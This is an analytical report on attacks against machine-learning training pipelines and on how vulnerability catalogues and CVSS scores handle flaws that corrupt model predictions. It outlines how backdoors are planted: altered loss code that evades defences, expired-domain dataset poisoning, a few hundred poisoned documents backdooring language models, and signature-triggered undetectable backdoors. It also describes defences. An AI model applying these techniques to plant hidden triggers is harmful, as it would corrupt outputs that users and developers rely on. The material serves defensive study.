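Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered three kinds of defence. The first searches for a small pattern that makes the model give every image the same label, the second looks for suspicious behaviour on triggered inputs, and the third limits the influence of unusual training examples. They found that the attack could evade each kind by adding a term to the loss that trains the model to look normal to that defence, though the attacker would have to anticipate which defence the victim uses.

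The extra calculations slow training and use more memory. The altered code can reduce both effects by attacking only one batch of training examples in ten and replacing half the examples in that batch. A victim could notice the remaining slowdown only if they knew how long training should take on that hardware.

Automated tests were unlikely to catch the altered code either. Tests in three popular PyTorch repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, this type of attack has the widest range of victims, because many projects share the same low-level code.

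That assumes the attacker can get the code into a shared package. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put theirs into their own copy of a popular library and didn't test whether its maintainers would accept the change. A careful reviewer would have a good chance of noticing code that adds triggers to training examples. The first wave of the Ultralytics attack bypassed such review because the malicious code was never in the public repository. The backdoor code and this way of distributing malicious code have each worked separately, but nobody appears to have combined them in a real attack.

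As with sabotage by an insider, removing the bad package afterwards would not repair the models that it had trained.

### Buying part of a dataset

Training data can also change after a dataset is compiled. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), because a later developer receives different pictures from the ones the dataset's compilers saw.

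"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets that developers use to train image models, by spending $60 on expired domains in 2022. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures at 0.15 cents each. The paper also reports a search for signs that somebody was already using the attack, which found none.

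The attack works because the downloading program accepts whatever picture it finds at an address. Encrypted connections don't help, because an attacker who buys the domain can get a valid certificate for it. The attack affects only developers who download the data while the attacker controls the domain, so a copy made before the purchase is safe.

### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption, often made by researchers, that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. They trained language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

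In one study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. A larger training set gives less protection than people had expected, because it does not simply dilute the poisoned documents.

In this simple backdoor, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, which users would probably notice. A backdoor that makes the model give convincing false answers or write insecure code is more complicated and may need more documents. The largest models in widespread use have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for them. Souly and colleagues also saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model. The attacker has to get the documents past any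 filters, and later training on clean data may weaken the backdoor.

The result makes small gaps in data security more important. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of a collection of 100 million documents would have 10,000 of them, 40 times as many as the experiment needed. The comparison is rough, because the expired-domain study covered images and this one covered text.

An attacker can poison training text without exploiting a system flaw, by publishing 250 web pages under their own name and waiting for a developer to collect them. The dataset then contains what its compilers chose to include, and the problem is their choice. If the attacker instead takes over an expired domain that the dataset links to, the developer trains on content the compilers never saw.

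### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays someone else to train a model. It proves that the trainer can return a model that performs well but contains a backdoor the company cannot detect by examining the model, provided that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

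The first method works with any model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The backdoored model checks whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of its values, form a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. If they do, it outputs the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it outputs what the original model would. A tester could find the toy classifier's backdoor by setting the third input to 1, but has practically no chance of guessing a valid signature. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't make a new one without the key.

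This hides the backdoor only from people who test the model by sending it inputs. Someone who can read the model's weights and structure might notice the part that checks signatures. The second method hides the backdoor from such a person too, even if they also have the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training starts with a layer of random numbers. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look just as random but contain a pattern only the attacker can use.

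The proof means that no efficient test of a finished model can rule out every possible backdoor. It doesn't show that such backdoors are common, or that anyone can hide one from someone inspecting the weights of a modern language model. The second method covers only special types of network, which don't include large language models.

The proof also doesn't rule out checks on how the model was made. If the company has an untampered copy of the model, it can use a checksum to detect that the attacker's version is different. A company that trains its own model with trustworthy code and its own random numbers removes the opportunity the second method relies on. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into securing the training process than into searching finished models for backdoors.

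### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, and customers who used it avoided the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version.

A version number doesn't guarantee what is in a package, so PyPI recommends lock files, which record each package's checksum as well as its version. A lock file made before 25 December 2022 would have blocked the false torchtriton, because the package's checksum wouldn't have matched the recorded one. But people install nightly versions to get the newest code, so they are less likely to use a lock file. A lock file also doesn't protect against a package that was already malicious when the developer created the file.

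A developer can also refuse any package less than, say, three days old. This wait would have blocked all the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Ultralytics. The first malicious Ultralytics version was available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). If the false torchtriton appeared on 25 December, the wait would have blocked it only until the 28th.

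Waiting works only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime. PyPI received its first report of the LiteLLM attack after 79 minutes, but a package that affected only a model's answers to triggered inputs could easily go unnoticed for three days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so developers need a way to install those immediately.

### Build provenance and reproducible builds

Build provenance is a record of where a package came from and how it was made. PyPI lets projects publish signed provenance records, called attestations, that link a package to the build system that produced it. In the Ultralytics case, the second wave of malicious packages had no attestations, so an installer that required them would have rejected that wave. The first wave came from the project's real build system and would have passed. Investigators later used the records to determine that the attacker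 had tampered with either the source code or the build.

PyPI also offers Trusted Publishing, which replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived ones. Ultralytics had switched to it but hadn't revoked its old token, which therefore still worked. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after its own attack. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner can't read the upload credentials. Ultralytics' *New Release* describes a publishing process similarly divided into stages.

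A reproducible build goes further because anyone can build the package from the public source code and should get a file identical to the published one, byte for byte. If the files differ, somebody may have added code that is not in the public source. This check would have exposed the first wave of the Ultralytics attack, since the miner was not in the public repository. After it was attacked, LiteLLM did a simpler version of the check, comparing the contents of earlier releases with the source code for each one, and found that they matched.

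Pure Python packages are fairly easy to compare in this way. Compiled GPU libraries are harder, because a different compiler version can change the file without changing what it does. A reproducible build also can't reveal malicious code in the public source. If a maintainer had accepted the altered loss calculation, every rebuild would contain the same backdoor.

The same limit applies to repeating a whole training run. The second run could use the same compromised package and produce the same backdoor, unless somebody has checked the code and data independently.

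### Component inventories

A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every package in a system and its version. It lets an operator quickly find which systems contain a package that turns out to be malicious, though it doesn't detect malicious code itself. Such an inventory was useful in the LiteLLM attack because other packages could install LiteLLM without the developer requesting it. Schneier on Security includes keeping these inventories among the "really boring things" people need to do to secure these libraries.

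To protect prediction integrity, the inventory has to cover the software that trained the model as well as the software that runs it. If a company used a malicious package for one training run in March and removed it in April, an inventory of the server in May would not show it, but the model might still have a backdoor. The company therefore needs to log the exact packages used in each training run.

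In May, Ultralytics (2026) began saving a description of the latest code change with each trained model, which helps developers trace the model back to its source code. This is much weaker than a signed list with checksums, because the description is easy to copy and doesn't identify every installed package.

### Dataset hashes

Dataset compilers can protect against attackers who buy expired domains by publishing a hash of every picture along with its address. The developer's program then discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. An attacker who buys a domain can still remove pictures from the training set, but can't replace them with different ones.

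Checking each picture's checksum also rejects harmless changes. If a website resizes a picture or saves it in a different format, the checksum changes even though the picture looks the same to a person. A strict check can shrink the dataset over time. A looser check that accepts similar-looking pictures would keep more of them, but an attacker might be able to hide a small trigger in one. Storing a full copy of the original pictures avoids the problem but takes much more space, and the dataset's creators may not have the right to distribute them.

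A matching hash shows only that an item hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, so it would not detect documents that were already poisoned when the compilers collected them. Carlini and colleagues describe another such attack, in which someone edits Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy of the site is made. Even if an editor soon reverses the change, the copy keeps the false text, and its hash matches. Compilers could reduce this risk by collecting pages at unpredictable times, or by leaving out edits that editors have not had time to review.

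## How vulnerability catalogues classify, count and score these flaws

A company that runs a model can't fix every flaw in its software at once, and most security teams rely on public catalogues to decide what to fix first. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the three most important, which are CVE, CWE and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The NVD, which NIST runs, adds severity scores and patch details to the CVE records. None of the three has a standard field for what a flaw does to a model's predictions.

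### What each scheme sorts on

A malformed image could overrun a buffer in an image library and change one of a classifier's weights, causing the classifier to mislabel other people's images. CWE classifies flaws by cause, so this one belongs under out-of-bounds writes, whatever kind of program it occurs in and whether it changes a weight or damages a log file.

Kim's thesis sorts large classes of system vulnerability by the effect each could have on an AI system. Of the published schemes, it is the closest to what an operator needs, because it connects a flaw in the platform to the classification the model produces. However, Kim demonstrated only one attack, on a memory-safety flaw, so the rest of the scheme depends on argument.

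Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 ways an attacker can make a machine-learning system fail and six ways it can fail by accident. For each attack, they note how much the attacker must know, whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether it breaks access rules in the traditional sense. Only four of the 11 attacks break those rules, while the other seven, including adversarial examples and data poisoning, need no more access than an ordinary user has.

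The malformed picture belongs in the last of the 11 categories, exploiting software dependencies. That category also covers bugs that leak data and bugs that crash the server, so Siva Kumar and colleagues mark it as a threat to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their comment that "a trusted party is misusing their access" doesn't fit their example, in which the attacker only submits a corrupt image.

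One paper's evidence for attacks on the model supply chain comes from a public collection of models for the Caffe framework. One model's checksum didn't match the published value, and 22 models had no checksum. The paper presents the mismatch as a sign of tampering, though an author who updated a model but not its checksum would produce the same mismatch.

Microsoft's severity table separates attacks that manipulate one response from attacks that manipulate the model during training. It rates poisoning a model as critical if the model makes decisions about other people or shows them content, but low if only the attacker sees the results. The rule covers tampering with training code and settings as well as data, so it would presumably apply to a compromised package that planted a backdoor. Manipulating one response is rated critical only if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or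 act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the attack only changes the output, Microsoft calls it a content issue and judges it under its responsible AI principles. The malformed picture changes the weights directly, so Microsoft would assess it under its older rules for tampering.

Banerjee and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by layer (application, software or hardware) and by the attacker's access. They would put a malformed picture in the software layer and a Rowhammer bit flip in the hardware layer, even if both changed the same weight to the same value. This helps an operator decide who should fix the problem, but flaws in different categories can do identical damage.

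Several schemes leave out the malformed picture. In *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) sort by the asset an attacker exploits, such as a dataset or a trained model. They recognise that a conventional attack on the software or hardware can make a model misbehave, just as data poisoning can. But they exclude conventional attacks from their survey and refer developers to general security standards, which they say don't address machine learning. A developer who reads both the survey and the standards could learn how a stray write happens and how a model goes wrong, but not how one leads to the other.

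*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's current taxonomy, makes the same distinction. NIST therefore records the flaw in the image library in the NVD and describes manipulated predictions separately.

The newest scheme is from the American research organisation RAND. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined the components of generative AI systems, from training data to user interfaces, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from software flaws because they come from how models learn, and many can be only partly patched. The researchers judge that training data presents the greatest overall risk.

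Many of these weaknesses do not affect prediction integrity, since a model that has learned undesirable behavior can still run exactly as intended. RAND's classes overlap with system flaws mainly where someone tampers with training data or other material the model takes as input.

CWE has added a few entries for AI. CWE-1426 covers programs that use a generative model's output without checking it properly, for example by running code that the model wrote. CWE-1039 covers systems that don't handle adversarial examples adequately. CWE-1434 is the closest to prediction integrity, since it covers settings that make a generative model's output too unreliable. Stray memory writes and wrong arithmetic remain under the general entries, which is sensible because a programmer repairs a stray write the same way whatever the program does.

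### What the counts measure

*Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects for building or running language models. The table shows the causes of these vulnerabilities.

| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper control of a resource | 242 | 45.7% | A program writes a file outside the intended folder |
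| Improper neutralisation | 133 | 25.1% | A program runs hostile text as a command |
| Improper access control | 65 | 12.3% | A former member can still edit an organisation's prompts |
| Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions | 14 | 2.6% | A program divides by zero |
| Other | 75 | 14.2% | Various |

Improper neutralisation means a program passes text to another component without disabling the parts that the component would interpret as commands. In 28 of the 133 cases, the text came from a language model, and the program treated it as safe.

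The way Wang and colleagues collected the reports affects these figures. They started with 4,157 records, reduced them to 597, and discarded 68 of those after reading them, leaving 529. The 597 included 397 that had appeared on huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software, so the table partly reflects what huntr's users look for and what the site accepts. Four projects account for a third of the 529 vulnerabilities, and one, the chat application AnythingLLM, accounts for 49.

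Front-end applications had 210 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 in software for serving models and seven in software for inference. Web applications are easier to test, and many more people know how to test them, so these counts don't show that inference software is 30 times safer. The study includes only five vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, but the security company Cyera alone later found ten.

Patches were available for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities (56.7%), though developers may have fixed more since the study ended. Wang and colleagues found that 24 of the 300 patches (8%) were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. A flaw in LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, let hostile prompts run an attacker's code. The developers blocked code that contained certain patterns, but people found ways to write hostile code without them. An operator therefore can't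 always assume that a flaw marked "fixed" in a catalogue is gone.

Lai and colleagues counted 3,049 vulnerabilities in five deep-learning frameworks and libraries up to January 2023, of which 2,154 (71%) were in TensorFlow. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects to publish its own security advisories, which the team used to tune the search. The number of TensorFlow flaws in the NVD rose from 34 in 2020 to 407 by January 2023, probably because people began to search for and report them rather than because the framework became 12 times as dangerous.

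To find vulnerabilities that had no CVE number, Lai and colleagues searched descriptions of code changes for terms such as "crash", "attack", "overflow" and "null pointer". The search terms include numerical errors such as division by zero, but nothing like "incorrect result" or "loss of precision". The search would have missed a silent miscalculation if the developer who fixed it described it only as a wrong result, so their total is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

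Broader counts differ on how many CVE records concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classified 1.57% of them, or about 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, and the rest involved attacks on models. The security company Trend Micro, quoted in Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, counted more than 2,100 AI-related records in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of that year's total. That one-year count is higher than Maugeri's for the whole period, so the two must define "AI-related" differently. For example, a flaw in a web library that many AI products use could reasonably be counted as AI-related or not.

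Most problems never reach the CVE catalogue. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 discussions of security on GitHub and Hugging Face, and fewer than 0.1% had CVE numbers. The discussions can't be counted as separate vulnerabilities, because several may concern the same flaw, some turn out to be misunderstandings, and the keywords and trained classifier used to find them can make mistakes. Even so, the gap is large enough that a project may have no CVE records simply because nobody submits them.

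### Why the counts can't rank harm to predictions

A record in these catalogues identifies the flaw and the software, but it usually doesn't specify the model, the part of the prediction that changes, or whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. Two flaws of the same type can differ in all three.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, 130 of the 529 vulnerabilities are path traversal flaws, in which a program doesn't check a file's path properly and lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Two of these flaws count equally toward that total, although their effects differ. One, in the model-management tool MLflow, let attackers delete files, which mainly threatens availability. The other, in the inference server TorchServe, let them write files wherever the server had permission to. If one of those locations held a model, the attacker could presumably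 replace it and control every later answer.

A flaw's label can also fail to show that the flaw directly affects predictions. In Lunary, a platform for managing applications built on language models, a user whom an organisation had removed could still use an old token to edit its prompt templates, and so change what the model received. The catalogue classifies this flaw as improper privilege management, a label that would apply equally if a former employee could still change the colours on a dashboard.

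The counts also don't measure how many predictions a flaw could affect. A bug in a library that thousands of services use counts once, the same as a bug in an application with a hundred users. Ranking vulnerability classes by these totals would put path traversal far ahead of bit flips in GPU memory, even though bit flips are among the few flaws that researchers have used to ruin a real model's accuracy. Bit flips barely appear in the counts because they come from the design of the chips.

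### Wrong answers and CVE numbers

Catalogues can leave out a flaw because its only effect is a wrong prediction. Stevens and colleagues noticed this when they disclosed a handful of bugs to the software's maintainers. The three that allowed code execution or a crash received CVE numbers. The bugs that led only to wrong predictions or clusters did not, even the one that corrupted Malheur's feature matrix. The researchers report that many of these were marked "won't fix", but that can be at most three of the bugs they list, because Malheur's maintainer fixed the feature-matrix bug.

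Stevens and colleagues concluded that people misunderstood the threat. They also pointed out that responsibility for such bugs was unclear. Malheur's developers might not expect to be held responsible for a flaw in libarchive, and OpenCV's developers might not want to slow their library down to handle images an application should have rejected.

Most wrong-result bugs arguably should not receive CVE numbers. Fuzzers such as NNSmith can find hundreds of bugs in PyTorch in a few hours, most of them mismatched numerical results. If each one received a CVE number, security teams would have to read hundreds of records about differences that no attacker could use. A better rule would be to assign a number only if an attacker can trigger the bug and someone else relies on the result. The Malheur bug would qualify because the attacker's file could affect samples that other people had submitted.

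Practice has only partly changed since then. The cache collision in vLLM has a CVE number, although its effect is to mix one prompt's results into another's. So do 14 of the 104 bugs from the FUEL project. CVE-2025-46148 is the clearest case, because the only effect its description mentions is an incorrect result from a PyTorch function. According to MITRE's record, MITRE itself assigned the number, reserving it in April 2025 and publishing it in September. The number is therefore not evidence that PyTorch's developers regard the bug as a security problem.

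Nobody appears to have measured how often maintainers still refuse to assign numbers to misprediction bugs, so these cases can't show how common the change is. Many companies may not be ready to receive such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

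Workloads have also increased sharply, according to a survey of people who attended the CVE Program's conference on AI, nearly half of whom receive and check vulnerability reports (*CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026*, 2026). Staff under that pressure probably won't have time to work out how each flaw would affect a prediction unless the person who reports it has already done so.

### Scoring one flaw

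A CVE number is less useful if the severity score beside it is misleading. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, using a formula published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. In version 3.1, the base score is the sum of the exploitability and impact scores.

CISA scored CVE-2025-46148. For exploitability, it chose the most serious option in every category. An attacker can work over the network, doesn't need special conditions or a login, and doesn't need another person to do anything. The formula assigns a number to each choice and multiplies them:

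exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

For impact, CISA had to rate the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, which count as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. If the harm stays within the vulnerable component's own security boundary, as CISA judged here, the formula is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

CISA rated the flaw's impact on confidentiality as low and its impact on integrity and availability as none, according to the Linux company SUSE's page on the flaw. The impact score is therefore 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounding up to one decimal place gives the published score of 5.3.

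The low rating for confidentiality is hard to explain, because a wrong distance between two lists of numbers doesn't reveal a secret. The table shows the scores the formula would give with other ratings and the same exploitability.

| Confidentiality | Integrity | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (CISA's rating) | None (CISA's rating) | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| None | Low | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| None | High | 3.60 | 7.5 |
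| None | None | 0 | 0 |

Moving the low rating from confidentiality to integrity would describe the flaw better, but the score would stay the same. A team that sorts its work by score alone would therefore not notice the error, while one that filters for threats to integrity would miss the flaw. A copy of the record that OSV updated in July 2026 still lists no effect on integrity.

The integrity rating concerns data that an attacker can modify. Under FIRST's definitions, it is high if the attacker can modify everything that the component protects, or can modify less but with a direct and serious consequence. It is low if the attacker can change some data but can't control the result, or can change only a limited amount. These definitions suit files and database records but are harder to apply to PairwiseDistance, where the program calculates the wrong number without anyone altering stored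 data.

They also don't measure how wrong a prediction becomes. In the toy classifier, a stray write might change the first weight from 2 to 2.002 or from 2 to 1. Both modify a single stored number, but only the second changes the answer for (1, 1) to "no". A scorer could call the second change serious and rate it higher, but the definitions don't specify what counts as serious for a prediction. High is also the top rating, so a flaw that reduces a face-recognition system to guessing and a flaw that makes it accept one chosen impostor could both add 3.60 to the score, although a security guard would notice the first within minutes and might never notice the second.

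Most of the difference between two scores can come from how hard the attacks are. The vLLM cache collision has a low integrity rating and no other impact, so it gets the same 1.41 points for impact as CVE-2025-46148. Its total is only 2.6 because the attack is much harder. The score would be the same whether the collision reversed an answer or slightly changed its wording.

A newer version, CVSS 4.0, rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to the systems that depend on it. In principle, this suits machine learning well, because a scorer could record that a fault in PyTorch leads to wrong decisions in a product built on it. But the separate rating helps only if the scorer considers the effect on predictions. The software-security company Mend.io gives CVE-2025-46148 a score of 6.9 under CVSS 4.0 but rates the effect on integrity as none, even for PyTorch itself.

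### General scores or AI-specific ones

The best reason to keep general scores is that a security team has to compare flaws in all kinds of software. If AI flaws had their own scale, the team couldn't tell whether an 8 for an inference server was more urgent than a 7 for the company's email system. Besides, most AI-related flaws in Maugeri's study were traditional ones. An attacker who can run code on a server can do much the same things whether it hosts a model or an online shop, and the existing formula scores that case adequately.

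A library's developers also can't know how other people will use it. A wrong distance might make a music service suggest an unsuitable song or make an airport gate admit the wrong traveller. CVSS lets operators adjust a score to suit their own system. Under version 3.1, an operator for whom integrity is especially important can multiply the integrity value by 1.5. If CISA had rated the effect of CVE-2025-46148 on integrity as low, and on confidentiality as none, this adjustment would raise its score from 5.3 to 6.1. But the published integrity rating is none, which has a value of 0, so multiplying it leaves the score at 5.3. The operator can override the rating first, but would have to know that it was wrong.

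People who want AI-specific schemes argue that existing schemes rest on the assumption that a patch will remove the flaw. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or reduce performance. It recommends that disclosures emphasise ways to limit the damage. A similar problem affects ordinary bugs in training software. Updating PyTorch to correct its distance function doesn't correct a model already trained with the wrong distances. An operator can't learn from the score or the fixed version number that the model may need retraining.

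*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes an AI version of CWE and a minimum set of details for describing each AI vulnerability, and calls for new ways to score severity. The minimum details are probably the most useful part. A single score for damage to predictions would be difficult to define, because the same flaw affects models very differently. When Guo and colleagues overwrote a tenth of the first layer's weights with chosen values, a Vision Transformer's accuracy fell to chance, but ResNet-50 still labelled more than half its images correctly. A score based on either model would mislead users of the other.

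Separate catalogues are also hard to maintain. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, sorts problems partly by their effects. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 vulnerabilities on the database's website, 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years. The project was still active in 2025, when it published two incident reports. It covers the development of AI systems rather than their operation, so an operator would find little in it about inference servers or shared GPUs.

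A small change to CVE records would avoid most of these problems. The general score could stay the same, and the description could add which part of the prediction the flaw changes, whether an attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives, whether the damage survives a restart, and whether anyone has demonstrated it. The person who reported CVE-2025-46148 could have supplied most of this in a few sentences, which would have made the integrity rating of "none" much harder to defend.
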